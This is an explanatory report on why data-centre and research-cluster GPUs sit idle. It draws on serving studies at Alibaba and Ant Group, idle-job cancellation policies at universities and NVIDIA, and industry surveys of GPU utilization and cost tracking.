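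Autoscaling adds and removes copies of a model as traffic changes. It follows the daily rise and fall of traffic well but is too slow for sudden bursts. A GPU stores intermediate results for all the text in each request it is handling in the key-value (KV) cache. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cache can grow 3.2 times larger within ten seconds, while starting another copy of the model can take several minutes. Each running copy therefore needs spare capacity to handle bursts until new copies are ready. One commercial autoscaler targets 60% GPU utilization by default, and some platforms keep an extra copy running for five minutes after a peak.

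Without autoscaling, the operator has to pay all week for enough GPUs to handle the weekly peak. In three traces that the MOLT study compares, peak load was 1.7, 3.0 and 4.1 times the weekly average. GPUs bought for those peaks would average between 24% and 59% of their peak load.

A model also takes up GPU memory while idle, because its parameters must be loaded before it can respond to a request. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, takes up 43.9 gibibytes of an H100 whether or not anyone is using it. In one test of the model, heavier traffic required 51 gibibytes for the KV cache, but only 25 were available beside the parameters. The model had to be split across two GPUs, each of which then had 32–44 gibibytes unused. An operator can't return part of a GPU, so this spare memory stays allocated to the service.

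### Full memory and idle processors at Alibaba

Online inference, which answers requests as they arrive, is just over half of the workload on Alibaba's ASI cluster. Li and colleagues report how heavily it used the GPUs:

| Online inference on ASI | GPU memory used | SM utilization |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (median) | 30% | 6% |
| Generative models | 94% | 5% |
| Older kinds of model | 20% | 6% |

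The older models, which recommend products or read text in images, account for about 70% of online-inference GPU hours, which is why the overall memory figure is much lower than that for generative models.

A figure as low as 5% probably means that most of these GPUs had no request to work on most of the time. Memory limits probably don't explain it. Li and colleagues describe generative serving as limited by memory. A GPU can work on only as many requests at once as fit in its memory, and generating each token requires reading a lot of data from memory. But time spent waiting for memory counts as busy, so a GPU that was constantly answering requests should score much higher.

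The requests may not have needed all the memory counted in the 94% figure, because serving software often claims most of a GPU's memory when it starts and fills it as requests arrive. An operator who looked only at memory would think these GPUs were nearly full, even though their SM utilization would suggest they were nearly free.

Popular models had higher utilization. Alibaba's Qwen language models had a median SM utilization of 26%, 2.7 times that of models that predict ad clicks and 9.6 times that of BERT. Li and colleagues don't explain why Qwen's figure was so far above the 5% for generative models as a whole. Less popular models may have pulled the overall figure down, or the two figures may have been averaged over tasks differently.

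*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports low utilization. In an experiment, the researchers replayed 24 hours of recorded production requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight NVIDIA H800s, and SM utilization averaged 18.9%. This is weaker evidence than ASI's because the result depends on how many GPUs the researchers chose to use. With four, each GPU would have had about twice as much work. An operator might still choose eight, partly to handle bursts. The paper also reports that in three five-minute windows of a Microsoft trace, the busiest second had between 1.6 and 4.2 times the average number of requests.

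### Many models with few requests

A company that offers hundreds of models has a second problem, which is that customers hardly use most of them. Alibaba Cloud Model Studio is a service through which customers send requests to models that Alibaba hosts. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, counted 779 models there, which ran on about 30,000 GPUs and received 167.6 million requests. Their percentages give the following totals:

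| | Models | Requests | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely called | 733 (94.1%) | 2.3 million (1.35%) | 5,300 (17.7%) |
| Popular | 46 (5.9%) | 165.3 million (98.65%) | 24,700 (82.3%) |

Each GPU assigned to a popular model handled about 16 times as many requests as one assigned to a rarely called model. The comparison is rough, because some requests take much more work than others. Rarely called models received fewer than 0.2 requests a second per GPU, although a well-used GPU can often handle several.

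The obvious remedy is to let several models take turns on one GPU. It saves less than one might expect, because a language model can take many seconds to finish an answer. If requests arrive at random, the average number of models with a request in progress is:

active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

At Alibaba, a rarely called model received a request about every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it. Out of 100 such models, a little over 46 would be active at any moment, although together they receive fewer than four requests a second. If each GPU has to finish an answer before switching to another model, the operator needs about 46 GPUs for the 100 models, or roughly one for every two.

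Xiang and colleagues' system, Aegaeon, can switch models in the middle of an answer. A GPU generates some tokens with one model, moves that request's KV cache off the GPU, loads a second model to work on another request, then returns to the first. Users may not notice the pauses, because the system can hold back tokens generated early and release them at a steady pace. The researchers cut switching time by 97%, and one GPU could then serve up to seven models.

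In a trial that had run for more than three months, Aegaeon reduced the number of GPUs serving a few dozen models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole company's GPUs. The 979 GPUs saved equal about 3% of the 30,000 in the survey, and even freeing every GPU assigned to a rarely called model would release only 17.7% of them. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since confirmed that Model Studio uses Aegaeon's core technology, again for dozens of models.

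*C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on another Alibaba trace, which covers 89 models over three weeks. The median active model was idle in 96% of the hours observed, which means it received requests in only about 20 of the 504 hours. About 83% of models were active in fewer than a fifth of the hours.

These percentages appear to describe 59 models that received at least some traffic, which would leave 30 that received none. Luo and colleagues say the trace covers language models, but one of the two sources they cite for it is a study of diffusion models, which generate images, so it may include both. The trace shows that long gaps are normal for individual models, but Luo and colleagues don't report how many GPUs each model held, so readers can't calculate from it how much GPU time Alibaba lost to those gaps.

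### Three thousand GPUs without traffic at Ant Group

The most extreme case comes from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind Alipay. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system for lending out the GPUs of idle services. To find out how many GPUs could be lent, the researchers first looked for services with little traffic.

The researchers chose services by their activity on a single day. A service qualified if it received at most 0.05 requests a second, or one every 20 seconds, and used at most ten copies of its model and at most ten GPUs. It also had to be more than a day old and run on NVIDIA H20s or similar GPUs. About 1,000 services met these conditions, and together they held about 4,000 GPUs.

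The researchers then followed the services through an ordinary week and the week of China's National Day holiday. Only 243 services, with 1,182 GPUs, received any valid inference traffic in either week. The other roughly 750 services held about 3,000 GPUs, and the only activity on those GPUs came from health checks, small automatic requests that test whether a model still responds.

According to Shi and colleagues, the platform keeps these services deployed for rollbacks and later tests. In a rollback, engineers return to an earlier version of a model because the new one has failed, and this is quickest if the earlier version is still running. So the GPUs may have been left idle on purpose. Whether they were wasted depends on how often anyone needed a rollback and how quickly it had to happen. A team that can wait five minutes for the old version could keep it on disk without using a GPU.

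The study leaves out the information needed to judge this: how long the services had been without traffic before the two weeks, how many were used later, and whether their owners knew the services still held GPUs.

The 3,000 figure also can't give a rate for the whole company. Shi and colleagues chose services for their low traffic, and they don't say how many GPUs Ant Group has in total. Over two weeks, a service that runs a report at the end of each month could look unused. The researchers counted only requests that came through the platform's gateway. They write that all inference traffic passes through it, but any request that reached a model another way would be missing from the count.

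The services were chosen because they had little traffic on one day, but for some of them that day was a poor guide to the following weeks. In the ordinary week, about half of the services with traffic averaged more than 0.05 requests a second, and the busiest reached about 100. An operator who had switched off the busier services on the evening of the quiet day would have caused trouble.

### Putting a model to sleep

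An operator can free the GPUs of an idle service by shutting down every copy of its model, which is called scaling to zero. The next request triggers a cold start, in which a server starts the program, loads the model and prepares it to run. For GLM-5.2, a large language model spread across eight H20 GPUs, Shi and colleagues measured cold starts of 244–277 seconds, which is longer than most users would wait for an answer.

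ModelLess puts the model to sleep instead. The program keeps running and holds a copy of the parameters in the server's main memory, but gives up its GPU memory, so another model can use the GPUs. Because the program has already done its preparation, waking it mostly means copying the parameters back. GLM-5.2 went to sleep in about one second and woke in 2.9–4.4 seconds, and a model with about 32 billion parameters woke in less than a second. (ASI's Standby scheme falls in between, since it has to restart the service's main program.)

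A sleeping model still takes up main memory, which is much cheaper than GPUs but limits how many models can sleep on one server. GLM-5.2 needs 373 gigabytes for its parameters alone, and in one test two sleeping or active models and their caches filled about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes.

To estimate how much GPU time a fast wake-up would free, the researchers simulated the ordinary week for the 1,100 GPUs whose services had traffic. In the simulation, a service went to sleep after a set time without requests and woke when the next one arrived. Services were asleep for 47.8% of their GPU time when the limit was 60 seconds, and 26.7% when it was 30 minutes.

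The shorter limit frees more GPU time but interrupts borrowers far more often. At 60 seconds, the owner's traffic reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day, versus about three at 30 minutes. Half of the sleeping periods lasted about a minute or less, but periods of more than an hour made up 59% of the sleeping time, so a borrower would get most of its time in long stretches.

### Why a slow start rules out most lending

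Owners can't lend all of their services' sleeping time, because they have made promises to their users. Shi and colleagues tested each service against a fairly lenient standard. A service passed if wake-ups delayed fewer than half of its requests and at most 0.5% waited longer than 90 seconds, when requests time out. If a service failed, they assumed it had to keep its GPUs.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a day, with ten gaps long enough for it to sleep. If the model wakes in five seconds, ten or slightly more requests are delayed by up to five seconds, and none times out. The service passes easily, and other jobs can use its GPUs while it sleeps.

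If the model takes 240 seconds to start, the first request after each gap waits that long, and any request that arrives in the next 150 seconds waits more than 90 seconds. At least ten of the 1,000 requests time out, or 1%, which is twice the limit. The service therefore has to keep running all day, so none of its idle time can be lent, even during hours without requests.

A longer idle limit would mean fewer wake-ups, but it also leaves less time to lend. With limits between 30 seconds and five minutes, 69–85% of the services failed the timeout rule under a 240-second start. The table gives the share of GPU time that remained available under different promises, with the best idle limit for each service:

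| Promise to users | 5-second wake-up | 60-second restart | 240-second cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of requests delayed | 47.7% | 42.5% | 34.4% |
| The same, and at most 0.5% time out | 47.7% | 42.5% | 7.8% |
| Average delay below 2 seconds | 46.5% | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| At most 10% of requests delayed | 34.0% | 24.8% | 19.4% |
| At most 1% of requests delayed | 14.9% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

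The first two rows differ only in the timeout rule. The rule has no effect when a model starts in 5 or 60 seconds, because nobody then waits as long as 90 seconds. When a model takes 240 seconds to start, the rule cuts the available time from 34.4% to 7.8%. A one-minute restart would be almost as good as a five-second wake-up for a service that only has to meet this lenient standard, but a service that promises a low average delay needs the five-second wake-up.

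The summary of the ModelLess study compares "about 38%" with "under 8%", but it calculates the two figures differently. The 38% figure, or 417 of the 1,100 GPUs, uses a 60-second idle limit for every service and subtracts the time a borrower needs to load its model and leave. The 8% figure uses the best limit for each service and subtracts nothing. Calculated the same way, the figures are 47.7% and 7.8%, so the faster wake-up matters even more than the summary suggests.

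These percentages are upper limits. The simulation assumes that there is always other work to fill the gap, that the free GPUs are in places where that work can use them, and that all copies of a service are idle at the same time. It also leaves out the few seconds that the owner's request waits while the borrower clears the GPUs. The researchers assumed the 60-second restart and did not test it on real hardware.

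The 38% excludes the 3,000 GPUs without traffic. No user would have noticed if the models on these GPUs had been asleep during those two weeks, but each health check would have woken them. Shi and colleagues estimate that up to about 3,000 more GPUs would become available if the platform answered health checks without waking the model. Together with the 417, that would be around 85% of the GPUs in their sample.

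### A four-hour test

The researchers also tried lending on one server with eight H20s. They replayed almost four hours of requests, 336 in total, to a production search service that used four of the GPUs. Whenever the service had been idle for 30 seconds, it went to sleep and GLM-5.2 used all eight GPUs to process a queue of long documents.

Running alone, the search service would have kept the eight GPUs computing 1.0% of the time, or about 2% for the four it used. Lending raised the figure for all eight to 51.5%. The search service spent 296 seconds computing answers and 209 seconds responding to health checks, so a monitoring system that recorded only GPU activity would have overstated how much people used the service.

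Half of the search requests got their first token within 176 milliseconds, but about 12% waited more than two seconds and the slowest 1% waited ten seconds or more. Platform-wide averages hide such delays. In the simulation with a two-minute idle limit, only 0.1% of all requests were delayed, but in about a tenth of services, most requests were delayed. People called these services so seldom that the model was usually asleep. These services have the most GPU time to lend, but their users would experience most of the delays.

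### Models that stay busy

A popular model can run short of GPUs during bursts of traffic. Xiang and colleagues show ten minutes of traffic for one of Alibaba's most popular models, which has 270 billion parameters and ran on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs. It received several hundred requests a second, and some bursts exceeded the capacity that Alibaba had reserved for it, while hundreds of other models on the same platform received almost no requests. Xiang and colleagues don't report how busy the popular model's GPUs were on average, so the cluster may still have had spare capacity between bursts.

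The clearest example of a model keeping its GPUs busy comes from Ant Group's four-hour test, in which GLM-5.2 ran on borrowed GPUs. It was computing for at least 62% of the time it held them, and for 94% if pauses of up to three seconds between steps are counted. It always had more documents in its queue, and nobody was waiting for any particular one. The search service on the same server was almost always idle that afternoon.

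## How do operators find idle GPUs and take them back?

To reclaim an idle GPU, an operator needs a reading of the GPU's activity, a record of whose job holds it, and a rule for how long it may stay idle. Some clusters lack one of these. An operator who has all three can warn the job's owner and, if the GPU stays idle, end the job.

### From a counter to an owner

Operators of NVIDIA GPUs usually get readings from the company's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which records each GPU's utilization, memory use and power. The readings identify the GPU but not its user, so operators have to combine them with records from the scheduler, which on research clusters is often the free program Slurm. According to NC State's *What the Cluster Does Automatically*, the university's cluster links readings to jobs by starting DCGM tracking on each allocated server when a GPU job begins.

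The University of Chicago's Data Science Institute (DSI) has scheduler records of which GPUs are allocated to jobs, but no data on how much the jobs use them. UChicago DSI's *Utilization*, a page of its public dashboard, reports that jobs held 77.7% of the available GPU-hours in the year to date, or 73.5% if the total includes hours lost to breakdowns and maintenance. Both percentages count allocated hours, whether or not the GPUs were in use. UChicago DSI's *Methodology* explains that a job using one of its eight H100s looks identical in Slurm's records to a job using all eight.

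The institute therefore labels its figures "Allocated, not measured". It has written the software to display SM activity and power, but has not installed the programs that export readings from each GPU. Until it does, it can't apply an idleness rule, because every GPU in a running job appears to be in use.

A GPU can also be busy without being assigned to a job, for example when someone logs in to a server directly and starts a program there. Boston University runs a separate program that finds and ends any process using a GPU that the scheduler has not assigned to it.

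### NVIDIA's own clusters

NVIDIA runs a programme on its research clusters to find idle GPUs and take them back. In an undated blog post, it divides GPU waste into failed hardware, healthy GPUs without a job, jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently, and jobs that hold GPUs without using them. It rates inefficient use as the most frequent problem and jobs that leave their GPUs completely idle as moderately frequent. The programme deals only with the idle jobs.

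The engineers combined DCGM readings with Slurm's job records, available at five-minute intervals. They counted a job as idle after an hour of continuous GPU inactivity, so that normal pauses for downloads, data loading and checkpoints would not count. The causes they found included data processing that needed only CPUs, jobs that had reserved a whole server by mistake, stalled jobs, slow downloads and interactive sessions left open.

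They then built a "job reaper" that ends jobs after prolonged inactivity. Users can adjust its threshold to suit work with long pauses. A "linter" looks for configuration errors, such as a job that reserves every GPU in a server but uses only some of them. Another tool cancels chains of follow-on jobs that users queued to get around time limits but no longer need. Researchers can also see their own idle GPU time on an internal website.

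NVIDIA reports that idle waste fell from roughly 5.5% to about 1%. If these are shares of GPU time, which NVIDIA doesn't specify in its post, the drop would free the equivalent of 450 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. The initial 5.5% is far below the 24% deep-idle time that Lei and colleagues found in long university jobs, partly because NVIDIA ignored pauses of less than an hour.

The measure also relies on ordinary GPU utilization, so it would miss a stall like the B300 deadlock. NVIDIA plans to switch to a more precise counter.

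### Five written rules

Several universities and national centres publish their rules for ending idle jobs. The table compares the rules in UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* (University of Florida), UVA Research Computing's *User Notification and Enforcement* (University of Virginia), NSC's *Berzelius Compute Node Guide* (a Swedish national machine) and Northeastern Research Computing's *IdleBot*, along with Boston University's rule.

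| Centre | What counts as idle | Waiting time | Emails | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Any GPU in the job at 0% utilization | 1 hour | None mentioned | L4 GPUs, for now |
| Virginia | Zero GPU use | 3 hours from the start, or 5 hours in a row after earlier use | Two warnings, then a notice | Interactive and dedicated queues, paid time, jobs under 3 hours, approved users |
| Berzelius | Moving average below 100 watts per GPU | First hour exempt | Hourly notices of cancelled jobs | Interactive jobs for 8 hours, reservations, approved projects |
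| Northeastern | "Under-utilized" GPU; no figure given | 1 hour | Warning after 15 minutes | None mentioned |
| Boston | All GPUs in the job idle | 2 hours | Notice on termination | Some hardware that research groups bought |

The centres treat partly idle jobs differently. A job that uses only one of its eight GPUs would lose all eight after an hour in Florida, but could keep them in Boston. Princeton University's software for cancelling jobs lets the operator choose. The university's *Automatically Cancel GPU Jobs at 0% Utilization* gives an example setting that spares any job using at least 80% of its GPUs, such as seven out of eight.

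Rules also differ in how they treat a job that works for a while and then goes idle. Berzelius at first averaged each GPU's power over the whole job. In *Automatic termination of inefficient jobs* (2023), Henriksson announced a threshold of 60 watts, slightly above the 52 watts an idle GPU draws. Suppose a GPU draws 300 watts for five hours and then goes idle. Its average stays above 60 watts for another 150 hours. Berzelius now limits every job to three days, so this job would reach that limit before the rule could end it.

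Henriksson (2024), in *Important updates to scheduling policy and automatic job termination*, named forgotten jobs as the reason for changing the formula. Berzelius now uses an exponential moving average, in which older readings gradually lose their weight. For the same GPU, the average t minutes after it goes idle is:

average power = 52 + 248 × e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ determines how quickly old readings lose weight in the average. If τ is about 37 minutes, the average drops to the new limit of 100 watts after one hour. That is roughly the delay the operators wanted, though they did not publish their exact settings.

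Princeton's software seems to have the same weakness as the first Berzelius rule. It treats a GPU as unused only if every reading is zero, and according to its second warning to the owner, any GPU activity will prevent cancellation. A job that computed for ten minutes and then sat idle would apparently not be cancelled. Health checks on an unused model could also keep a serving job from being cancelled.

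Power readings can reveal some stalled jobs that utilization readings don't, but the threshold for ending a job has to suit the GPU model. In NSC's sample readings, an idle A100 draws 56 watts and an idle H200 draws 76. An idle B300 draws about 135 watts, so a rule that ends jobs when the GPU draws less than 100 watts would never end one on a B300.

Users can also evade a rule on purpose. Some University of Florida users ran fake workloads to keep their GPUs from appearing idle, and UFIT Research Computing now responds with a two-week account suspension. The National Research Platform, a cluster that many US institutions share, may ban users whose batch jobs end in a "sleep" command, according to its *Cluster Policies*. A fake workload is harder to find than an idle GPU because the GPU's counters show real activity.

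### Half an hour or two hours?

Cancelling idle jobs after a shorter wait recovers more GPU hours but also ends more jobs that were about to start work. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines idle capacity at the authors' university as under 5% GPU utilization for 30 minutes. The paper uses this definition only for measurement, but it can also illustrate what would happen if an operator used it to cancel jobs.

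Suppose a job reserves eight GPUs and spends its first 45 minutes downloading data. GPU utilization stays at 0%, so the operator's software ends the job after half an hour. The job has used four GPU-hours (8 × 0.5) and produced nothing. If the download can't resume where it stopped, the job will fail at the same point every time the owner submits it. *Why Did My Training Job Stop?*, a help page from Ben-Gurion University, warns that the university's idle timeout can end jobs during long data loading.

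A one-hour rule would let this job begin training. A job like the one in Lablup's project that took more than eight hours to start would have lost its GPUs under every rule in the table, unless it was exempt.

Data from Princeton give an idea of what a longer wait costs. The 44 or so jobs in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that left their GPUs idle for more than eight hours held about 1,650 GPU-hours in total, assuming that users had reserved the whole cluster. The next table also assumes that each job had one GPU, like most jobs there:

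| Waiting time before cancellation | GPU-hours the 44 jobs would still use | Share of their idle time recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 44 | 97% |
| 2 hours | 88 | 95% |
| 5 hours | 220 | 87% |

Almost all of this time was in jobs so long that even a slow rule would have recovered most of it. A fast rule would also recover more time from shorter idle jobs, of which about 30 lasted between two and eight hours and about 160 between ten minutes and two hours. In total, a half-hour limit would recover roughly 110 to 360 GPU-hours more than a two-hour limit, or at most 0.5% of the cluster's capacity over the ten days.

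Wrongly cancelling between 28 and 90 downloads like the one above would offset that entire gain. The owners would also have to queue again, which could take days at Princeton. The estimate leaves out jobs that went idle after using their GPUs for a while, so the total gain from a faster rule could be larger.

Operators can reduce false alarms without lengthening the wait for everyone. UFIT Research Computing advises users to prepare their data in a CPU job and start a GPU job only when that has finished. Berzelius offers a queue called "safe", in which the system never ends a job for low use. According to Henriksson, the operators deliberately gave it too few GPUs. Its users therefore wait longer for their jobs to start, which discourages anyone who doesn't need the protection.

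DICC (2026), the University of Malaya's computing centre, may cancel any job that uses less than 10% of its resources for a third of its running time. A three-hour job could therefore be nearly idle for an hour before it risks cancellation, and a three-day job for a day, so a forgotten job wastes far more if it is long.

### Notebook timeouts

Notebook services usually have their own timeouts, which often depend on the user's activity instead of the GPU's. The Littlest JupyterHub (TLJH), a package for running a small notebook service, checks each user's notebook server every ten minutes and shuts it down after an hour without activity, according to TLJH's *Culling idle notebook servers*. *Cull resources*, from 2i2c, which runs notebook services for researchers, explains that activity in the process that runs the code also counts. A long CPU calculation can therefore keep a session open and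 tie up any GPU attached to it.

CSU TIDE, a California State University service, shuts down a notebook after 12 hours without interaction from a browser tab, according to its *JupyterHub Release Notes* (2025). The operators cut the limit from 48 hours, hoping to free some of the many GPUs that users had requested and then left unused. They set no limit on total running time, so a user who keeps a tab connected may hold a GPU indefinitely. A user who closes the tab during a calculation can lose the session after 12 hours even if the GPU is busy, so the operators recommend batch jobs for long calculations.

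Unity, a cluster that the University of Massachusetts shares with other universities, applies both kinds of rule. *Unity Digest 1/27/26* (Saloio, 2026) announced that the operators would stop notebook sessions after one to two hours of inactivity and end jobs that left large GPUs idle for a sustained period, including jobs that requested several GPUs and used one. Unity (2026) later set a two-hour grace period for the GPU rule, with warning emails, starting 15 June, and threatened to bar users who repeatedly tried to get around the rule.

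### Do users respond to feedback and charges?

A warning helps only if the owner doesn't already know about the problem. Kaczmarski, Narębski and Przymus (2026) argue in *Underutilization in Research GPU Clusters* that users rarely detect their own inefficiency. They sent a questionnaire to 50 active users of a cluster at Warsaw University of Technology and received 33 valid replies. Only 29% of respondents often checked how busy their GPUs were, while 47% rarely or never did. Many assumed the scheduler ensured efficiency.

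Of the same respondents, 88% said they would change their settings if someone showed them a problem. Kaczmarski and colleagues conclude that users are willing to make changes but lack feedback. The survey is weaker evidence for willingness than for the lack of feedback, since people who would ignore a warning may also ignore a questionnaire, and the study did not test whether anyone changed their settings.

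In *Automatically cancel jobs not utilizing their GPUs*, a message to other Slurm users, Dick (2020), a cluster administrator, wrote that most people he emailed about idle GPUs were grateful, because they hadn't known that their jobs weren't working. Others kept leaving GPUs idle without apology, and he changed their jobs to a type that the scheduler can interrupt when someone else needs the GPUs.

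Feedback can also arrive too late to free an idle GPU. Harvard's research computing group, FASRC, uses Princeton's software to review each week's jobs on a Tuesday. According to FASRC's *Job Defense Shield*, the group emails users whose jobs used their GPUs less than 25% or not at all, with advice on likely causes. Users who don't improve may lose priority, have jobs cancelled or be banned. The emails may improve a user's next job, but the idle job has often ended by the time they arrive.

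NVIDIA writes that making the figures visible was enough to improve behaviour. It doesn't report how much of the drop in waste came from visibility and how much from the reaper, which would have reduced waste even if users hadn't changed their habits. UFIT Research Computing says its rule shortened queues, and Henriksson reported a significant improvement on Berzelius, but neither gives numbers.

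The closest thing to a controlled test concerns energy use, not idle GPUs. For *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025), 90 people played a game in which they had to assign computing jobs to four machines before their time or budget ran out. The game randomly gave them one of three versions:

| Version | Average energy used | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for running time | 3,262 kWh | 14.5 |
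| Pay for running time, energy use displayed | 3,142 kWh | 14.9 |
| Pay by a formula based on energy | 1,928 kWh | 9.7 |

Displaying energy use made no significant difference. Charging for it cut consumption by 41%, but players also completed a third fewer jobs, partly because the researchers couldn't convert the budget exactly. Energy per job, calculated from the averages, fell 12%, from about 225 kWh in the first version to 199 in the third. The study found that players who paid for energy used significantly less even when they completed the same number of jobs, mainly because they chose more efficient machines.

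There is less evidence from real clusters. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (Eich, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics institute in Aachen that sends its users weekly reports on the energy their jobs consume, but it estimates the effect only by simulation. One of the *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly questioned whether feedback on energy use works. It argues that this criticism often rests on short studies of small groups who probably already cared about the environment, and it proposes a trial across several computing centres.

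Google has more experience with charging its own teams for computing resources. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely and Winget, 2025) describes an early experiment in which teams bid for long-term quotas. Higher prices led some teams to move from crowded clusters to emptier ones, while others paid large premiums to avoid adapting their programs.

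Sivan and colleagues report that in Google's current market for AI chips, a dashboard shows every team its balance, its rate of spending and the price of each type of chip. Users can set a maximum price for a job, but most keep the default settings and let the software bid for them. The market's 93% occupancy may therefore be due more to automatic reallocation than to people changing their habits.

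Google's charges and the rebates from Alibaba's SpotGPU both give teams a reason to release idle hardware. At the University of Virginia, by contrast, researchers who buy computing time can leave a GPU idle without UVA Research Computing ending their jobs.

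## Are GPUs watched more closely than ordinary servers?

"Watching" a GPU can mean tracking its cost, tracking its use, or knowing what its program is doing and whether anyone needs the result. A finance department may see the bill for 100 rented GPUs without knowing that 40 are idle. An engineer who sees that a GPU is 90% busy may not know that its user gave up on the experiment last week. An operator who exempts paying customers from a rule on idle jobs may still know what they pay and how little they use their GPUs.

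There are good reasons to expect people to watch GPUs more closely than ordinary servers. Gil (2026) writes in *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* that an idle processor core costs cents an hour, while an idle GPU costs dollars. Other users are often waiting for the same GPU, so they have a reason to complain when it sits idle. GPUs also have built-in counters that show when they are idle.

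Companies may not watch GPUs more closely than ordinary servers. A company that has reserved GPUs for a year pays the same whether or not it uses them. The team that requests the GPUs is often not the team that pays for them. Even an owner who notices that a GPU is idle may keep it for fear of a shortage.

### Cast AI's figures for GPUs and processors

Gil is president of Cast AI, a company that sells software for cutting cloud costs. Cast AI's *kubernetes optimization report* (2026) compares GPUs with ordinary hardware in clusters that run Kubernetes, a free program that many companies use to distribute their software across servers:

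| Resource | Average utilization, 2024 | Average utilization, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors (CPUs) | 10% | 8% |
| Memory | 23% | 20% |
| GPUs | Not reported | 5% (data up to April 2026) |

The figures come from direct measurements of tens of thousands of clusters on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* reports 23,000 clusters. Cast AI took all the readings before the clusters' owners switched on its automation, and its press release (Cast AI, 2026) calls the clusters "non-optimized".

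The sample therefore consists of organizations that later became Cast AI customers. The previous year's edition, Cast AI (2025), drew on more than 2,100 organizations and left out clusters with fewer than 50 CPUs. A company that already managed its hardware tightly had less reason to sign up, so the average for all companies may well be higher. Cast AI also benefits from a low figure, because it sells the remedy. In its press release, Gil says that "autonomous optimization is the only rational response" to rising prices.

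The 5% for GPUs and the 8% for CPUs may not measure the same thing. CPU utilization is normally an average over all of a server's cores, so one busy core out of 64 reads as less than 2%. If Cast AI's GPU figure comes from NVIDIA's standard counter, which doesn't measure how much of the chip is busy, the share of GPU capacity in use was lower than 5%, and the gap between GPUs and CPUs was wider than it looks.

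GPU utilization in this sample is slightly lower than CPU utilization. It should be higher if high prices were enough to make companies manage GPUs more tightly than CPUs. The lower figure is only weak evidence against the price argument, because GPUs are harder to keep busy. Dozens of small programs can share a server's CPUs, while Cast AI found that hardly anyone shares GPUs.

Some clusters are used much more than average. One cluster of 136 NVIDIA H200s sustained 49% utilization, ten times the average. Gil attributes the gap "almost entirely" to technique, but that cluster may also have had steadier work. A company that trains models around the clock can reach 49% with much less effort than one that answers occasional requests.

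### What companies say about their own GPUs

In a September survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 81% of respondents whose organizations ran AI in production said their GPUs were idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August (*VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, 2026).

*意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reports that 79% of companies used less than half of their GPU capacity in the third quarter, with the monthly figure staying between 77% and 81%. The three surveys had 385 qualified respondents, who worked for organizations with at least 100 employees or advised them as consultants. The 79% is probably based on fewer than 385 answers, since the September figure excludes organizations without AI in production.

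These answers are people's impressions, and the question can be interpreted in different ways. 机器之心 describes the same companies as having GPUs that are idle at least half the time and as having average GPU utilization of 50% or less. A GPU that runs all day at half its capacity is never idle, but a manager might still put it in this group.

The survey is consistent with Cast AI's data but can't confirm the 5% figure, because the survey's 79% would include companies whose GPUs are busy 45% of the time as well as those whose GPUs are busy 5% of the time.

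The two sources also seem to disagree about how much people know about their GPU use. Gil told TechNewsWorld that "almost nobody realized" how poorly they were using their GPUs, yet most of VentureBeat's respondents said theirs were idle at least half the time. Both could be right, since a manager may know that the GPUs are often idle without suspecting that the figure is 95%.

### Low use despite close attention

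GPUs can have low utilization even when their owner monitors them closely. If a service needs 20 GPUs for one busy hour a day and one for the other 23 hours, and its owner keeps all 20 running, average utilization is about 9%, however often the owner checks it.

Some of the idle time in both sources probably comes from companies keeping enough GPUs for peak demand. Cast AI found that GPU utilization varied widely within a day and between weekdays and weekends, and concluded that companies buy for their peaks. 机器之心 also notes that companies may deliberately hold some GPUs in reserve for peaks.

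Among the companies in VentureBeat's surveys that used their GPUs half the time or less, 70% planned to add, expand or replace an AI computing platform within a year. These plans may not be evidence of inattention to idle GPUs, because 90% of the companies that had them were considering public clouds or companies that sell access to models, and only 8% were considering more GPUs of their own.

According to 机器之心, engineers and business teams often prefer the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which a company can't install on its own GPUs. A manager could therefore know about the idle GPUs and still have to pay for access to those models.

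### Who tracks the cost?

A CPU core costs cents an hour and a GPU costs dollars, but operators usually rent or switch off whole servers, which narrows the gap. For example, if a core costs 4 cents an hour and a GPU costs $3, the GPU is 75 times as expensive. But a server with 96 such cores costs $3.84 an hour and one with eight such GPUs costs $24, about six times as much. The higher price still gives operators more reason to look for idle GPUs, though a forgotten ordinary server isn't cheap either.

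Few companies seem to have turned that reason into careful accounting. In September, VentureBeat asked 102 respondents whether they could quantify the return on their AI infrastructure:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, and they track it rigorously | 22% |
| Partially | 37% |
| Not yet | 37% |
| Not a priority | 4% |

Only 10% of respondents had a figure that their finance department had reviewed. Plans to spend more made little difference. Of those who intended to adopt a new platform within a year, 91% lacked a reviewed figure, compared with 89% of those with no such plans.

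Tracking a return is harder than tracking a cost because it requires estimating what the AI is worth to the business. A company may know exactly what its GPUs cost and still answer "not yet". VentureBeat's *The AI compute gap* reports that fewer than half of companies rigorously track their computing costs. Neither result shows whether the same companies track ordinary servers any better.

Part of the difficulty is that one team chooses the hardware and another pays for it. Debo Ray, founder of DevZero, which sells cloud infrastructure tools, told TechNewsWorld that this is why nobody revisits excessive requests. He described clusters with 96 GPUs at 23% utilization, in which 31 copies of programs were idle 22 hours a day.

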